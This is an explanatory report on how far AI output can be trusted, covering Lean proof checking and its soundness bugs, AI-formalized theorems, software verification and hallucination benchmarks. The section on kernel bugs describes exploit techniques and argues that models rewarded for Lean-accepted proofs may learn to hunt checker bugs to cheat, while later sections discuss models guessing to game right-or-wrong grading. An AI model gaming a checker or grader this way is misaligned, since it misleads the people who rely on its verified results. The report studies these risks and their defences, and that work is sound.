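A suitable program that receives the right expression already meets the standard of one error in a million. It does the same job as a calculator, and engineers can test it or prove it correct in the same ways. An ordinary program can also send every calculation to the calculator and print the result, which makes those steps just as reliable because the model can't skip the tool or miscopy its output. If a user types 4,827 × 391, a program can even read the expression without a model, although the whole system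 is then just a calculator.

AI does not yet meet the standard for turning a description into the right sum. To show that it did, testers would have to give it about three million varied problems with agreed answers and find no mistakes. Better models will probably misread fewer questions, but they can't find information that the user left out. In the retirement problem, a careful system would ask when the deposits go in, or state its assumption beside the answer. The user would then have to check that assumption.

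## Can a machine-checked AI proof be believed without reading it?

People can believe a machine-checked proof without reading it, as long as somebody has read the statement it proves and the definitions behind that statement. In August 2026 AI agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement of the theorem takes only a few lines. Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and a mistake in those definitions can make the proof worthless even if every step is valid.

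### How a proof checker works

AI companies mostly use a proof checker called Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. A person or an AI first writes a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition, and then a proof, usually as a series of short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction". A large program in Lean, called the elaborator, expands these commands into a proof that skips no steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the result.

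The kernel applies only a few rules. Suppose it is checking that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and it defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. So 2 + 0 is 2, 2 + 1 is the number after 2, which is 3, and 2 + 2 is the number after 3, which is 4. The two sides match.

In longer proofs, most steps apply an earlier theorem to a new case. To show that 101 is odd using the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd, a proof must include proofs that 101 is prime and that it is greater than 2. The kernel accepts that 101 is odd only after checking that both match what the theorem requires. Every chain of steps ends in definitions or in axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, relies on three standard axioms, one of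 which lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. If a model writes 999 faulty proofs and then a good one, the kernel rejects the first 999. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense," Kleppmann (2025) writes of language models in *Prediction*, because the checker makes the model try again. A weak model therefore takes longer and leaves more problems unsolved, but the residual error in accepted proofs stays close to zero. When no proof passes, the user gets no answer, which is a form of abstention.

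The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* prints extracts from their reasoning. On the last day, one agent reviewed a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) and passed it, although it was false. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. The counterexample saved the agents from wasting time trying to prove the lemma, but the final theorem was never in danger, because Lean's kernel would have rejected any such proof.

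### How a checked proof can mislead

Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile, meaning that Lean processes them and reports success. One validly proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one labels 1 a prime number.

| Misleading files | How they mislead | What exposes them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A definition or type does not mean what it seems to mean | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
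| 2 | The author added an axiom or left a gap in the proof | Listing the axioms that the proof uses |
| 1 | The proof skipped the kernel | Running the finished file through a kernel again |

A program can catch the last three, but the first three pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel written separately from Lean's own. They pass because the proofs are valid, even though they prove something other than the intended statement.

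Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a realistic example. A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem might say that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject every proof of it, so the author would soon notice the mistake.

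A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, so that above any number N there is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here are two attempts to write it formally:

∀ N, ∃ p > N, Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)

∀ N, ∃ p > N, Prime p → Prime (p + 2)

The two lines differ by one symbol. The top line means "p is prime and p + 2 is prime", which correctly describes twin primes. The bottom line means "if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime", and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Any even number above both N and 2 isn't prime, so it satisfies the bottom line. A proof of the bottom line takes a few lines and the kernel rightly accepts it, but it doesn't establish anything about twin primes.

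A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either mistake quickly. Reading a statement gets much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. Buzzard describes a formalization that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

People also have no way to test some statements. One example would be a theorem that no algorithm can multiply two large tables of numbers in fewer than a certain number of steps. The theorem is meant to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. If the formal definition of an algorithm left some kinds out, the proof could be valid and a faster method could still exist.

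### How often formal statements miss their target

Nobody seems to have measured how often mathematics is mistranslated into formal statements in general, but partial figures exist. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

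Smaller projects overstate their results too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of 26 Lean files behind claims on the project's own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. The translation system mentioned earlier was wrong on 15.5% of the answers it accepted.

These figures measure different things: unfinished work, careless descriptions and bad translations. But a rate of 13% or 15.5% is more than 100,000 times the working limit of one error in a million. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

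*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. So no program can do this translation correctly for every possible text. The result doesn't show how often a good translator fails on ordinary theorems, and it poses little difficulty for an expert who has one short statement to read.

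### Extra axioms and ways around the kernel

An author who can't prove a theorem can add it as an axiom, and the kernel will accept it. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unwritten parts of a proof. Both are easy to catch, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder. Anthropic's Fermat project fails to build if the final theorem depends on anything except the three standard axioms.

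The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even when the proof doesn't. When Artificial Wasteland rechecked its files with the newest version of Lean, the lists for eight theorems included an axiom that the site's pages had left out. In the example the site gives, the theorem and its proof were unchanged, but Lean had changed how it found a routine fact that the proof used. The extra axiom was one of the standard three, so it gave no reason to doubt the theorem, but an axiom audit should state which version of Lean it used.

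Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use this feature to define convenient notation and automate dull steps. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that an author could also use it to change what the word "theorem" does, so that what looks like a proved theorem means something different. A malicious file could even tamper with the copy of Lean on the user's computer.

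The recommended defence is a tool called comparator. Somebody first writes the intended statement in a short file that they trust. Comparator then runs the AI's code in an isolated sandbox and extracts only the finished proof, as plain data that can't run commands. It checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof from scratch. If the trusted file contains the wrong version of the twin prime conjecture, comparator will accept a proof of that wrong version.

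Other parts of Lean can fail as well. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Bugs in the kernel

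A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make every proof the checker accepts untrustworthy, because in logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

In January, Hanson (2026) posted *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, which creates a fake natural number by storing −4,294,967,296 where Lean expects a number that is zero or more. Lean then confirmed that this number was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it, although every natural number must be one or the other. From that contradiction, Hanson derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the result passed SafeVerify, a tool for checking suspicious proofs.

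People found more bugs in the summer with AI's help. Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found a kernel bug that could make Lean accept any theorem, according to Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026. The bug worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect comparator.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel had wrongly accepted. (The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.) The kernel, the program that checks Lean's proofs, had failed to check parts of certain complicated definitions, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported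 it, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour, according to the account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In August VulnCheck added a flaw involving this kind of definition to the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities (*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, 2026).

The main defence against kernel bugs is to use more than one kernel. Lean's June 2026 slides list the standard kernel, written in C++, and independent ones including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Programmers can submit their own kernels to a public website that compares them. If two kernels give different results on the same proof, at least one has a bug. Mario Carneiro and others are also trying to prove lean4lean correct.

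Nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz disproof. However, according to Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026, Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. A second kernel therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against a proof designed to exploit bugs in both kernels.

A proof checker's error rate depends on who writes the proof. An honest author who makes an ordinary mistake is very unlikely to hit on the strange construction that triggers a bug in the checker's kernel, but an author who wants the proof to pass at any cost may look for such a bug. AI companies reward models in training when Lean accepts their proofs, which could teach the models to search for bugs.

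Two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on how serious this risk is. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated proof passes comparator and gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, but turns out to have a flaw that takes 48 hours or more to find. Max expects models to cheat because training so often produces cheating, and points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was deliberately looking for all the Lean bugs it reported. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but doubts that a cheat could stay hidden, because experts can inspect a proof's exported data in many ways, whatever tricks produced it. In the Collatz case, simply writing out the bad definition as ordinary Lean code and reading it back in produced an error.

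Thomas's argument is convincing for famous theorems, which attract expert attention. It is weaker for a system that checks thousands of routine proofs a day and acts on each one immediately, since no expert would look at most of them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. People wrote the statement to be proved and sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote none of the proof.

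The agents proved 29,511 theorems that the final result depends on. Prove2Me, the platform they used, checked each theorem separately and assumed the ones it relied on. This is efficient but would allow a circular argument, in which two theorems each rest on the other. When the last piece was done, one agent therefore told the team that the result was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then rebuilt everything as a single Lean project, which rules out circular arguments. Comparator confirmed the statement and the axioms, and nanoda also accepted every line, after some small changes to make it faster.

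People had very little to read because the final theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Their definitions come from Mathlib, and experts have checked them carefully. The project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from the one the agents proved.

Most of the other theorems in the project need more caution. Some share their names with well-known results by mathematicians such as Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, but cover only the special cases this proof needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of the code with the published papers. The agents found many differences in scope and wording, but none that showed a mistake in either. The proof therefore makes it practically certain that Fermat's Last Theorem is true,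 but doesn't confirm every step of the papers it drew on.

Repeating the check takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build on a similar machine takes almost six hours. Updating the proof for newer versions of Lean also takes work. When the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, a range that includes the July kernel fixes, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

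### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem says that each one either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so probably nobody has checked all of it.

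In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that they had to prove it by another route.

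The statement here is hard to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib and written by AI, including definitions of the sporadic groups. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

This evidence is good, but it covers only some kinds of mistake. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof of it could exist. But if a definition were too loose, the list would include groups that don't belong on it. The theorem would then be weaker than mathematicians think, and the kernel would still accept the proof. At the extreme, a definition that every group satisfied would make the theorem trivial.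 Somebody still needs to read the 5,600 lines, though that is far less work than reading 43 million lines or 15,000 pages.

### AI proofs in ordinary prose

Most mathematicians still read and write proofs in ordinary language, where no kernel checks the steps. OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how accurate AI is at writing such proofs. Buzzard reports that three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of them came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs within four days of the release, although they consider that normal for research mathematics.

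About 400 of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so three retractions amount to about 0.75% of them, or 7,500 in a million. The true error rate is probably higher, because retractions count only the mistakes somebody has found. The 0.75% figure also covers only papers OpenAI chose to publish. Leech and colleagues put the success rate at 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave its model, and the release doesn't show how many of the other attempts ended in a convincing but wrong proof.

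Human proofs fail in the same ways. Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and after two months of intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. He needed another year to fix it. The flaw in the Unbalanced Group Theorem lasted much longer. AI may now make fewer mistakes per proof than many mathematicians, but it produces papers much faster than people can read them.

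Adding a Lean proof doesn't make the prose version reliable. If the prose contains a false step, the AI that translates it into Lean may reach the same conclusion another way without flagging the change. Lean then accepts the proof and the theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues examined one of OpenAI's best-known results, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite, and found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the prose. This mismatch doesn't refute the theorem that Lean checked, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an idea from the written proof has to check that part independently.

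Some mathematicians distinguish trusting Lean from knowing that a theorem is true. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such theorems but wouldn't claim to know they are true without studying the proofs. The same could be said of anyone who uses a calculator without redoing the long division. Friedman's point is a good reason to keep writing proofs that people can understand, but it doesn't suggest that checked theorems are likely to be false.

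### Proofs about software

In formal verification, programmers use a proof checker to show that a program behaves as it should. This used to take experts years. Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that AI would make it much cheaper, and wrote that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can find a crash only if it tries an input that causes one. Claude turned the tests into formal statements and proved that no input up to a certain size would cause a crash.

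The proofs cover the compiled program, the instructions that the chip runs, so a compiler mistake can't undermine the proofs. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that they total about 180 million lines in Rocq, another proof checker. A program with 18,000 instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes. One was a security hole in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

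It would be easy to read too much into the claim that AI has proved 123 libraries secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

| Part of the claim | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Whether its output is correct |
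| Code | 239 test entry points | Parts of the libraries that the tests never reach |
| Inputs | Less than 64 megabytes | Anything larger |
| Environment | A mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux | Other kinds of chip, faulty hardware, and any way that real systems differ from the model |

An image library that always displayed a blank picture could satisfy such a proof. To rule that out, somebody has to define the correct output, which is possible when a detailed standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows its published standard. Most software has no description that precise, and writing one raises the same problems as writing the formal statement of a theorem.

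Bugs in the parts of a program that a proof doesn't cover can be serious. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes tests of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs of correctness in Lean. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the code that reads the list of files in a ZIP archive. The code used the file size given in the archive without checking it, so a malicious archive could crash the program.

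The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs to run. A 156-byte ZIP file could list a file inside it as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 bytes long, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. When the runtime added a little space for its own records, the total wrapped around to 23, like an odometer passing its highest reading. The runtime then set aside 23 bytes of memory and tried to read the whole file into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

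## Can AI's factual answers be trusted without looking them up?

In general, AI's factual answers still can't be trusted without looking them up. On a hard test of factual recall in late 2026, the most cautious leading model got about 4% of its answers wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 got about 21% wrong. Letting a model search the web helps, but it also introduces new mistakes. A few narrow kinds of lookup could meet the standard of one error in a million, because an official record defines the right answer and an ordinary program can copy it.

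### Why a language model makes up facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

Some researchers trace AI's errors about facts such as birthdays to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from this text, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's, so it can only guess a birthday it has never read.

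Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by building on Alan Turing's method for predicting how often something new will turn up. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. The text usually gives a date, so a model that imitates it does too, but only one guess in 365 is right, so the model will get at least about 20% of such facts wrong.

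Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear once the singleton rate, s. Their full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples, the minimum is about 8%.

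The formula gives no minimum error rate for facts that nearly always appear more than once. For birthdays, the term 2/w alone is about 0.55%, so a singleton rate below that gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes on often-repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday. Their theory therefore doesn't rule out AI recalling very well-known facts as reliably as a calculator does arithmetic.

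The birthday result is a special case of a broader one, which concerns a test where half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test if we count it as judging a statement true whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate when it generates statements is at least about twice its error rate on the test, provided that there are far more ways to be wrong than right. If such a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it misjudges about half of them on the test, so nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong.

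This broader result also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Counting letters is hard for models because they read tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, spelled the word out and counted reliably.

### How a system can escape the bound

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that users' questions resemble the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also assume that facts are completely random, which exaggerates the problem for facts that a model can partly infer, such as what language someone speaks, given the country they live in.

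The 2025 result generalises one by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include users' questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

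Calibration is the assumption that matters most for users. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, because a badly calibrated model could imitate the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But developers train a model further before they release it, and that training can change how the model answers and teach it to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it uses a calculator and a database of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't rule out such a system, because the system isn't designed to match the text it came from and so has a large δ.

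### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even if models can learn to abstain, they still often guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading.

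They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a chance p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A model gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. At the calculator standard of 99.9999%, it would lose 999,999 points, canceling almost a million right answers. A benchmark with a few thousand questions could show that a model isn't careful enough, but it would be too small to confirm that a model meets this standard.

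Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has moved partly in this direction. Its main index of model capabilities gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on a factual test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also describes a test of legal work, outside the main index, in which a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

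### How often leading models guess

The factual test is called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. Each model attempts each question once, without search or other tools.

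Accuracy on this test is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that it did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. A hallucination rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. If A is the accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the error rate among the answers given is:

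(1 − A)h / (A + (1 − A)h)

If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, it gets two of the other 50 wrong and declines 48, so about 4% of its answers are wrong. If the rate is 59%, it gets about 30 wrong, which is 37% of its answers.

The version 1.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard and two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last two columns follow from the formula.

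| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 65% to 79% | 59% | 86% to 91% | 14% to 24% |

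Some of these figures are inferred. The leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. It got 79% right, so it must have got about 12% wrong. The same reasoning gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, which has a net score of 48. The firm's article gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra but ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy must lie between those of the two Claude models.

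Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a 4% hallucination rate on the leaderboard, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort. This explains why *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) credits Carbon, while the firm's October article gives 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. The 11% is for high effort, so Carbon guessed more when it reasoned more. Voss reports that the version of Carbon with the 4.2% rate got at least 45% of the questions right, so at most about 5% of its answers were wrong.

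### What the hallucination rate hides

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know very little. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. If a model with that rate knew the answers to only 5% of the questions, it would answer 7.6% of all the questions wrongly (8% of the other 95%), and 60% of the answers it gave would be false.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves nine without a full answer. If it got one of those nine right, its hallucination rate would go up from 57% to 60%, because the 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right, instead of 21. Its error rate among answers given would fall slightly. Under the weights in the firm's main index, its combined score for accuracy and avoiding hallucinations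 would drop a little, even though it would answer one more question correctly and make no more mistakes.

The net score doesn't have this problem, but it sets a lenient standard. A right answer adds as much as a wrong one takes away, so a model that maximized its expected score would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure.

Abstention also has a drawback, because it leaves questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon gave full answers to only about half of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the benchmark's older question set was five percentage points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. We can't tell from the published figures whether Argon had less factual knowledge or withheld some answers that would have been right.

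A model that knew as much as Claude Fable 5.2 and had Argon's lower hallucination rate would still get about 1% of its answers wrong, or 10,000 in a million.

### A year of progress on abstention

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, so about 43% of the answers it gave were wrong. The share of wrong answers from Google's leading models a year later is between 4% and 7%.

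Part of that fall may come from better questions. For version 1.1, the firm removed questions that had become too easy or had been public, and revised ambiguous and faulty ones. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old set and 4% on the new one, so its error rate fell from 13% of answers to 4%. Some of its earlier "hallucinations" may have been right answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

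Hallucination rates have not fallen in the same way for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a rate of 59%. Three of the four researchers who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, so the company has known about the incentive to guess since at least September 2025. Google's results show that a developer can train a leading model to guess much less. They also suggest why some developers might hesitate to do this, since on the old questions GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 13 points higher than Argon's and their overall scores were almost equal.

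### From hard questions to ordinary ones

These error rates are much higher than most users would see, because the firm chose hard questions and later removed those that were easy for leading models. As with Humanity's First Exam, the results can't show how much lower the everyday rate is. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 2% of all the questions incorrectly. Even if it made no mistakes on easier ones, it would meet the one-in-a-million standard only if at most about one in 20,000 everyday questions were that hard.

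The test also has too few questions to establish such a low rate. By the rule of three, a perfect score on all 3,000 questions would show only that the error rate was below 0.1%.

The theory suggests that everyday errors will occur mainly on questions about poorly documented facts. A famous person's birthday appears on thousands of pages, while a local councillor's may appear on only one. Most popular questions are about well-documented subjects, but almost everyone occasionally asks about something obscure, such as a small company, a minor illness or a relative's village. The model writes equally fluently about both, so the user can't easily notice the difference.

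### What search adds

Search lets a model look up an obscure fact instead of recalling it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations, but they add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If developers grade answers only as right or wrong, a model whose search finds nothing clear still scores better by guessing than by admitting that it found no answer.

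Search can also introduce new errors. The model may open the wrong page, misread the right one, combine two people with the same name, or add a detail that the page doesn't contain. Each step needs a very low error rate. If a model picks the right page 99.9% of the time and reports it correctly 99.9% of the time, about 2,000 answers in a million will be wrong.

News is a good test because recent events are often missing from a model's training text. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

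Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasters' association AIB. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of all answers, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details and outdated information.

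EBU (2025) reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers.

These percentages count whole answers, which usually contain several claims. If a typical answer made ten claims and mistakes fell at random, a 20% rate of major inaccuracy would mean that about 2% of individual claims were wrong. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for audiences, and a "significant issue" is partly a matter of judgement. But even if the journalists had overcounted major inaccuracies fivefold, 4% of the answers would still have contained one.

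The study, published in October 2025, tested assistants that newer ones have since replaced. BBC/EBU had already found some improvement since the BBC's first study, earlier that year. Newer models, at least Google's, have lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that invented details have become rarer. That test doesn't allow search, so it doesn't show whether sourcing has improved.

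### When the citation is wrong

A link beside an answer should make the answer easy to check, but only if the link is right. A companion toolkit by the BBC and EBU lists ways sourcing fails. An assistant may cite a page that doesn't exist, make a claim about its sources that nobody can verify, or credit the wrong outlet for a story that several have republished. The toolkit also lists an overconfident tone as a problem in itself.

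A bad citation can do more harm than a missing one, because a reader who sees a link may assume that somebody has already checked the claim. The broadcasters found serious sourcing problems in nearly a third of the answers they assessed.

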